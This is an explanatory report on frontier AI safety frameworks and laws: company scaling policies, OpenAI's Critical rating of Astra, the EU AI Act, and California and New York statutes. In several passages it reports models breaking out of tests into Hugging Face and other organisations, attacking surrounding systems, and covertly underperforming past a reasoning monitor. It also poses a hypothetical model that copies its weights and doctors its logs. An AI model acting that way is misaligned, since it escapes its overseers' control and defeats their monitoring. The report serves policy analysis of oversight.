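Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restated a public commitment, dating from 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This was the clearest promise to stop from any AI company until version 3.0 of the policy removed it in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

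Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

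Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. The promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and its own safeguards are worse. Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is probably the most likely case and the one in which a pause would have the greatest drawbacks.

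The change divided people who follow the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated it as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued for the revision. He thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter objected that Anthropic could have made the original promise conditional on other companies' behaviour but made it unconditional. That objection seems right. Anthropic may have good reasons for changing its mind, but people who relied on the old promise had no warning that it depended on rivals.

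The revision was partly a retreat, but it also added new commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. The company also added a published report on the overall risk of its models every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals against which it will grade itself. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to demand an outside review of these reports and to approve the reviewers. It also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this does not commit it to pausing.

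In July Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research. It would not count as a dramatic acceleration if progress would have been much slower without AI tools, but the overall pace stayed constant because other sources of progress were declining. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement and has proved difficult to define.

Under a clause dating from April 2025, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI reasons that its safeguards can do less good once another model already poses the danger. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This last condition prevents OpenAI from dropping to a reckless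 competitor's level, but would allow it to come close.

In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which it thought needed society-wide solutions, and began tracking AI self-improvement as a separate danger. It made nuclear and radiological weapons a subject for further research, arguing that building them requires scarce materials and that nobody can study this fully without classified information.

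Google DeepMind has no equivalent of Anthropic's old promise. It can count a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to accept the risk of releasing its own model, since a similar model is already available. It doesn't have to announce that it has done so. Anthropic can reason this way too, but its board and the Trust must both approve any decision in which this reasoning plays a major role. The reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company uses it, each release makes the next one easier to justify, and nobody is responsible for the total risk.

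The April 2026 revision strengthened Google DeepMind's framework by adding lower capability levels and a higher security standard. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, judged it an improvement overall but called the new governance section thin. The section is one paragraph long and does not identify the body that decides whether a risk is acceptable.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

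OpenAI's framework came under pressure in the summer of 2026. Its models had been getting better at hacking for a year. In an exercise where the model breaks into a system to find hidden text, GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 and a successor scored 76 percent that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach the framework's High level, and in February 2026 it released the first one it treated that way. At that level, the framework required safeguards against misuse before release, stronger security, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. During this period, the models under test got into Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that its monitoring had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools.

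On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a different model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue.

Whether that was enough depends on how one reads the framework. For a Critical model, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. On a strict reading, OpenAI had to stop all work on Astra unless such a standard already existed, and the framework did not contain one. OpenAI could plausibly reply that it had not yet formally rated the model Critical, and that the framework asks it to specify a standard but not to publish it. For a model that is only forecast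 to reach Critical, the framework calls for extreme caution and additional safeguards during development, and OpenAI did add some safeguards.

OpenAI also stated in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, when Astra may already have reached that level, the company was still planning the revision. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. New monitors checked Astra whenever it used tools, and OpenAI expected staff to stop the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false. The company estimated that monitoring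 added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

These measures were expensive, and the framework was only partly responsible for them. OpenAI later described the two-week pause in training as a response to the Hugging Face incident, which was an accident. The rating process then added to the restrictions.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. In an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* describes the change as a single leadership move. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Both sides agree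 that senior people in existing teams now handle the separate risks, and much of the dispute is over whether this arrangement counts as a team.

TNW fairly summarizes the arguments for and against such a change. Specialists who work beside the engineers may notice problems sooner, and a central team's warnings can be recorded without being acted on. But a single team sees how the risks fit together, and outsiders know whom to hold responsible. Neither arrangement would breach the framework, because it gives the important decisions to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board committee, and leaves OpenAI free to rearrange the staff who supply them with evidence.

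OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated Astra Critical and announced that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The evidence for the rating was strong. During a test that OpenAI had built from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it took over a computer through a well-protected browser.

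At this point the framework required safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI said it had both. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has further filters for the requests Astra doesn't refuse. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI limited access to the most advanced hacking functions and released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

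The system card also reports that when testers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly. There is no sign that Astra did this of its own accord, and a model hiding its hacking skill would be unlikely to get a Critical rating. But the whole sequence begins with a capability test, so if a future model can fail that test on purpose without anyone noticing, none of the later steps will take effect.

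### Who judges the company

Astra shows what self-governance can do. Only OpenAI had the model, so only its staff could have discovered within days that it might be Critical. They imposed new controls the next day. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, whereas an international standard can take years. Company frameworks also give legislators something to work from. Thresholds, evaluations and published safeguards existed in company policies before they appeared in law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document relating its practices to the new requirements in California and the European Union.

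Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign, according to Axios. She thinks the priority is for developers to give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. It may have been right, but the public had no common standard for comparing the two companies' decisions.

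The main objection to self-governance is that the company writes the rule, decides whether it has complied and can change the rule afterwards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer he works with make the final decision on most risk reports. In its notes on past versions, Anthropic (2026) describes an episode from 2024 that illustrates the objection. The company reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It judged that the delay posed minimal risk and extended the deadline to six months, on the sensible grounds that rushed tests were worse tests. Anthropic disclosed this voluntarily, but a regulated company would normally have to persuade someone outside the company before making such a change.

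In a more serious case, in May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument may be correct, but the timing means outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because it was wrong or because it was hard to meet.

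Independent scoring is one partial remedy. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade the leading developers. In July 2025 they graded seven companies on 33 indicators, including the quality of their safety frameworks. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C-. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AGI. The top grade in the December edition was again a C+.

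These grades predate the 2026 revisions, and the institute is not neutral. The experts also rely heavily on what companies publish or choose to tell them, so a developer can improve its grade by disclosing more without becoming safer. The low marks for long-term control are more informative than the ranking, because the companies had produced no plans for it.

The UK's AI Security Institute, an outside tester, examined OpenAI's Astra model and found that it had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and could not finish testing how well monitors could follow Astra when it worked as an agent. OpenAI published these limitations in the system card. Its framework provides for outside testing when OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible", so the framework did not require the company to wait for the results.

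## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess their safety and lets a public authority check those assessments. Most of the Act treats AI as a product. It bans a few uses and sets conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as software that sorts job applications. The 2021 proposal had no rules for models with no single use, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators added a chapter on them during the negotiations.

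### Which models the rules cover

Under Article 3, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different applications. The definition leaves out models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Developers of all other general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. (Open-source models are exempt from some of this.)

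Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

A model can enter this tier in two ways, according to the current legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. It qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model with an equivalent impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. An annex to the Act lists the criteria for designation, which include the model's size, its training data and how many people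 and businesses use it.

To make the first route easier to apply, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the law in a way that helps such developers, arguing that a model must have advanced capabilities and also meet the separate definition of systemic risk.

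### Working out the compute

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

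6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is 2 percent over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 and the presumption would not apply, although users would probably not notice a difference between the two models. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the estimate, so a very large model may have a fairly small total.

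Developers can calculate before training whether the rule will apply. But the calculation measures only training compute, and developers have found other ways to improve models' capabilities.

One is further training. The compute a developer spends on it before release counts towards the total, but a short course of reinforcement learning can improve a model's reasoning by far more than its share of the compute would suggest. When a different company retrains an existing model, the Commission's guidelines normally treat that company as the developer of a new model only if the retraining used more than a third as much compute as the original training.

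The other is computation at the time of use. Writing an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If the model above uses a million tokens to reason about a hard problem, it performs about 2 × 10^17 operations, which is one fifty-millionth of the threshold. None of these operations count toward the threshold, even if the extra reasoning lets the model solve a problem it would otherwise fail. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for reaching frontier capability below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation to produce its answers.

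The compute threshold also misses some specialised models. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway because it is among the most capable models of its kind. Designation is meant for cases like this, but the Commission would first have to show that a protein model is "general-purpose" at all, which looks harder than showing that it is powerful.

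The threshold can also cover too many models. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission explains that the tier is for models that are among the most advanced at a given time, so the models in it should change. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers ordinary models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) relays a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26, the figure that American rules have favoured, and to review it periodically. The Act tells the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary but provides no schedule or formula, and in July 2026 it was still 10^25. The 2026 paper also points out that regulators rely on compute figures that developers report themselves.

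These are good reasons not to treat compute as a measure of danger, but weaker reasons to stop using it as a first filter, because the Commission can add models below the threshold and developers can argue for exempting models above it. Both corrections depend on officials who understand individual models well enough to judge them.

### The duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives developers of systemic-risk models four duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that "may stem from the development" of the model (quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

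The law covers this in only a few lines, and the detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) resembles the companies' own safety frameworks. A developer that signs must write such a framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The framework must describe risk tiers and the safeguards for each, and estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

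Before releasing a model, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It reports its reasoning and results to the AI Office before release. It also runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points that may depend on training compute, who has access, or computation at the time of use. The Code therefore addresses one of the gaps in the threshold, but only for models already in the stricter tier.

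According to a summary by CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, every assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers must also look for other risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Code made assessing manipulation compulsory three months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework.

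The Code uses "loss of control" in its usual sense and lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication, self-improvement, power-seeking, and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. Developers must consider what a model can do, such as evade oversight or automate AI research, and what it tends to do. They must also consider its circumstances, such as which tools it can use and how closely people supervise it. The security measures treat the model as an insider that might copy itself out of the company or sabotage the company's systems.

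This account includes events well short of catastrophe. Pistillo (2025) and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, grade loss of control by its severity and duration. The July attack on Hugging Face would rank low on that scale because people could still shut the models down. The Commission nevertheless calls it a loss-of-control incident. That reading seems more useful for a regulator, which would otherwise have to wait for a case that nobody could reverse.

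The Code is more demanding than the company frameworks in some respects. It normally requires independent evaluators, and a developer can go without them only if it has looked for qualified ones and found none, or if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious injury. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

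As under the company frameworks, the developer chooses its own tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the AI Office can see the reasoning and act if it disagrees. Following the Code helps a company demonstrate compliance but, by the Code's own terms, is not conclusive evidence of it.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories to the Code included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Google signed despite worrying that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe, particularly through departures from EU copyright law, delays to approvals, or requirements that exposed trade secrets.

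Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, calling the copyright provisions an overreach and other parts of the rules harmful to innovation. The leading Chinese developers were not on the list of signatories.

The Act still applies to companies that refuse the Code. Meta must show that it meets the same duties in another way, without the benefit of a method the Commission has already accepted. Kaplan's objection has some legal merit, because the Code turns a few general sentences into dozens of specific measures that no legislature voted on. But a company that thinks a measure goes too far can propose an alternative, whereas without a Code it would have to guess what the AI Office considered adequate. xAI's choice suggests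 that safety was not the most contentious part of the Code.

### Enforcement in 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order developers to reduce risks. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In extreme cases, the Commission can have a model withdrawn or recalled. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

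Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff when these powers took effect. The unit has to assess the work of companies that spend billions on a single generation of models. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, and the Scientific Panel has been in place since June.

An amending law called the digital omnibus changed the Act shortly before enforcement began. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Yicai journalist 高 (2026) reports that it delayed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a product that other EU laws regulate. It did not change the August date for general-purpose models. From December 2026, it also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It gave the AI Office oversight of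 many applications built on general-purpose models, which national authorities would otherwise have supervised. Those authorities were not ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had told the Commission who their contact point would be.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes a shift from a very cooperative approach to one in which the AI Office expects developers to be prepared. The AI Office asked leading developers how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that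 ignores a first request can receive a second, and then a fine.

The subject had become urgent by then because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so his complaint may be about the timing of that notification.

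On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers it was "high time" to get their models under control. He mentioned recall as a last resort (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office decided that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It later asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. The Scientific Panel contributed some of these questions (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

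In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not fined anyone under these rules or restricted a model.

Four months is a short time to judge the AI Office's enforcement. The more worrying problem is that the office still depends on what companies tell it. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several civil society groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute and test results. The Act already lets the Commission demand access to a model and test it, but with 36 people it cannot do this often.

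### Products, tests and internal use

Most of the Act's duties begin when a company places something on the EU market or puts it into service. These terms come from product safety law and work for a toaster or a medical device, which can do little harm to the public before it leaves the laboratory. Critics argue that they don't suit an AI agent that attacks another company during a test, or a model that its developer uses internally and never sells.

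Much of the Act's text supports the critics. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before release, and the Commission's public guidance repeats the exemption. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports his remarks and an unnamed Commission official's reply. The official accepted that the Commission would not police the testing phase, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

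The comparison is a better argument for giving a regulator this power than for concluding that the Commission already has it, because the developer of an escaped model has not placed it on the market, even though the model has affected that market. The Commission's stronger argument is probably that Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, so a developer that sells models in Europe must manage those risks before release. The Commission would still have to reconcile this argument with the exemption and connect the duty to a model the company sold. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

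A developer may keep using a model internally for months after testing ends. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, examines the arguments for and against the Act covering this use. The Act covers a company that supplies an AI system "for own use in the Union", which could include use by a developer's own staff. It exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but a model that also writes code for commercial products would not obviously qualify. Pistillo concludes that the Act arguably covers internal deployment outside that exemption and does not cover the testing that comes before it.

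One difficulty is that "own use" applies to AI systems, meaning complete applications, while the rules for general-purpose models refer only to placing them on the market. A preamble to the Act treats a model as on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The preamble exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Location also matters, since OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work in the United States.

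| Situation | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A developer tests an unreleased model and the test stays contained | Exempt |
| The model escapes from the test and attacks a company in the EU | Disputed; the Commission thinks it can act |
| A developer uses an unreleased model for its own work | Unsettled; depends on the purpose, the place and the effect on others |
| A developer sells the model in the EU | Covered, and the Code requires risk assessment during development as well |

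The systemic-risk tier is adaptable, as its defenders say. The Commission can change the compute threshold and designate individual models. The list of risks already includes automated AI research and models that evade oversight, and the four duties are not limited to chatbots.

This flexibility covers which models are dangerous and what their developers must do, but not when the Act starts to apply, which is the deciding question in both incidents. A developer that kept its most capable model for its own research and sold only weaker ones could have a strong argument that the rules never applied to the most capable one. California's law avoids some of this uncertainty by explicitly naming internal use. The Commission cannot add such a clause by itself, so if the EU's courts agree with Scannell, the Parliament and the member states will have to amend the Act to close the gap.

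## Frontier AI laws in California and New York, and the proposed federal act

The California law that covers internal use is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year before signing it, he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

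New York also dropped a ban of this kind, which was in the version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators rewrite it along the lines of California's law, and the version she signed in March 2026 omits the ban. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

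### Who is covered, and against what

Both laws define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning by the developer. This is ten times the EU's threshold. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's act covers models developed, deployed or operating in the state and exempts academic research.

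The revenue test exempts small companies, but also a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. In California, such a laboratory would have to report a serious incident but would not have to publish a safety framework or tell the state about the risks of its internal research.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's final text largely adopts California's definitions.

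The states' harm thresholds are much lower than the one in OpenAI's framework, where severe harm starts at thousands of casualties. But their list of causes is narrower than the EU's because it omits large-scale manipulation. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that accumulates through many small events.

California's definition of a reportable "critical safety incident" has four parts:

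- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

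### What developers must disclose

A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it sets risk thresholds, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects model weights and uses outside evaluators. It must review the framework every year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days of making it. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. In California, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

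California's law requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, and a developer that does not can face a penalty. This is the law's most important change to the frameworks, which were once voluntary. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that a large developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

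California's SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The company can therefore aim higher in the voluntary policy than in the compliance framework, but only the framework is clearly enforceable under the law.

California protects whistleblowers who report a violation of the law or a catastrophic risk that endangers public health or safety. They may report to regulators or to their employer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so a programmer who happens to find a problem may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous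 internal channel. New York's final act has no whistleblower section and does not require outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### One incident under both laws

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue uses an unreleased model for its own programming work in San Francisco and New York. On the morning of Monday, 1 March 2027, its staff discover that the model has copied its own weights to a rented server and altered its activity logs to hide the transfer, though nobody is hurt.

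The company must first decide whether this is a critical safety incident. Neither the copied weights nor the loss of control makes it one, because nobody died or was injured. The altered logs probably do, as deception intended to defeat monitoring, if they show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company makes that judgement before any official hears about the event. Neither law would clearly have required a report if the model had copied itself openly. This is strange, because a model that escapes openly may be just as dangerous.

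If the company concludes that the incident qualifies, it must report to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, by Thursday morning. California allows 15 days, until 16 March, for a report to its Office of Emergency Services. If the escaped copy posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, for example by interfering with a hospital's computers, California would require the company to alert an appropriate agency, such as the police, within 24 hours.

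The situation would be less clear if another company had modified the model and was running it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's approval statement, which lets the original developer describe the limits of what it knows about such an incident.

Officials can then read the reports, but they can do little about the model. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if the company reported late, lied or broke its own framework. New York's limits are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU could fine a company of this size up to $60 million. Neither state's law lets officials shut the model down, delay its release or demand access to test it. They would need another law to do any of these, and probably a judge's approval.

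The case for relying on disclosure is that officials in 2025 did not know enough to write good technical rules and could learn from the reports. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. New York's new office can make rules, so it could ask for more detail as it learns. But disclosure reduces risk only if someone acts on it, and the public sees only the framework and the transparency report. The most informative documents, the incident reports and the summaries of internal risk, go to the state confidentially.

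### SB 53's first year

Around the time SB 53 took effect, developers began publishing frameworks, including Anthropic's compliance document. OpenAI published an account of its own compliance in May 2026. It is harder to establish how many incidents developers have reported, because the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027.

The first public dispute came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated this model as High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it had complied.

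The group could not sue, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under the law. The dispute also exposed a weakness in making companies' own frameworks enforceable, since OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence and an ambiguous promise is harder to enforce than a clear one.

### The federal government against the states

Eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Donald Trump issued an executive order that Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* described as "aimed at limiting state AI regulation". The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the RAISE Act could face such a challenge. Because an executive order cannot repeal a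 state law, the administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Congress had passed no comparable statute on frontier AI.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a federal act on AI, in a proposal reproduced in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. The act would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and from penalising developers when other people use their models unlawfully. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, their zoning rules, and control over their own use of AI. The White House also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to make rules for AI, so the proposal would have removed the states' frontier laws without putting much in their place.

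In June, two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, put forward a more substantial proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It has much the same compute and revenue thresholds as the state laws, and a similar definition of catastrophic risk. It would require large developers to publish a framework within a year. It would also write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, into law and authorise $100 million a year for it. Unlike the White House proposal, it would give federal officials power to make rules.

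The draft defines critical incidents more broadly than California does. The theft of model weights or loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, so the imagined escape would be reportable whether or not the model hid it. Any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" would also count. Read literally, this would require a report every time someone tricked a model into answering a forbidden question, which could make the serious cases hard to find.

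The proposed federal act's main innovation is the independent verification organisation, a private auditor with a federal licence. To get a licence, the auditor must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for assessing developers. Each large developer must hire one of these auditors and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Twice a year the auditor reports to the Center on whether the developer is following its framework and whether the framework is good enough. The state laws do not require an outsider to assess whether the framework is good enough.

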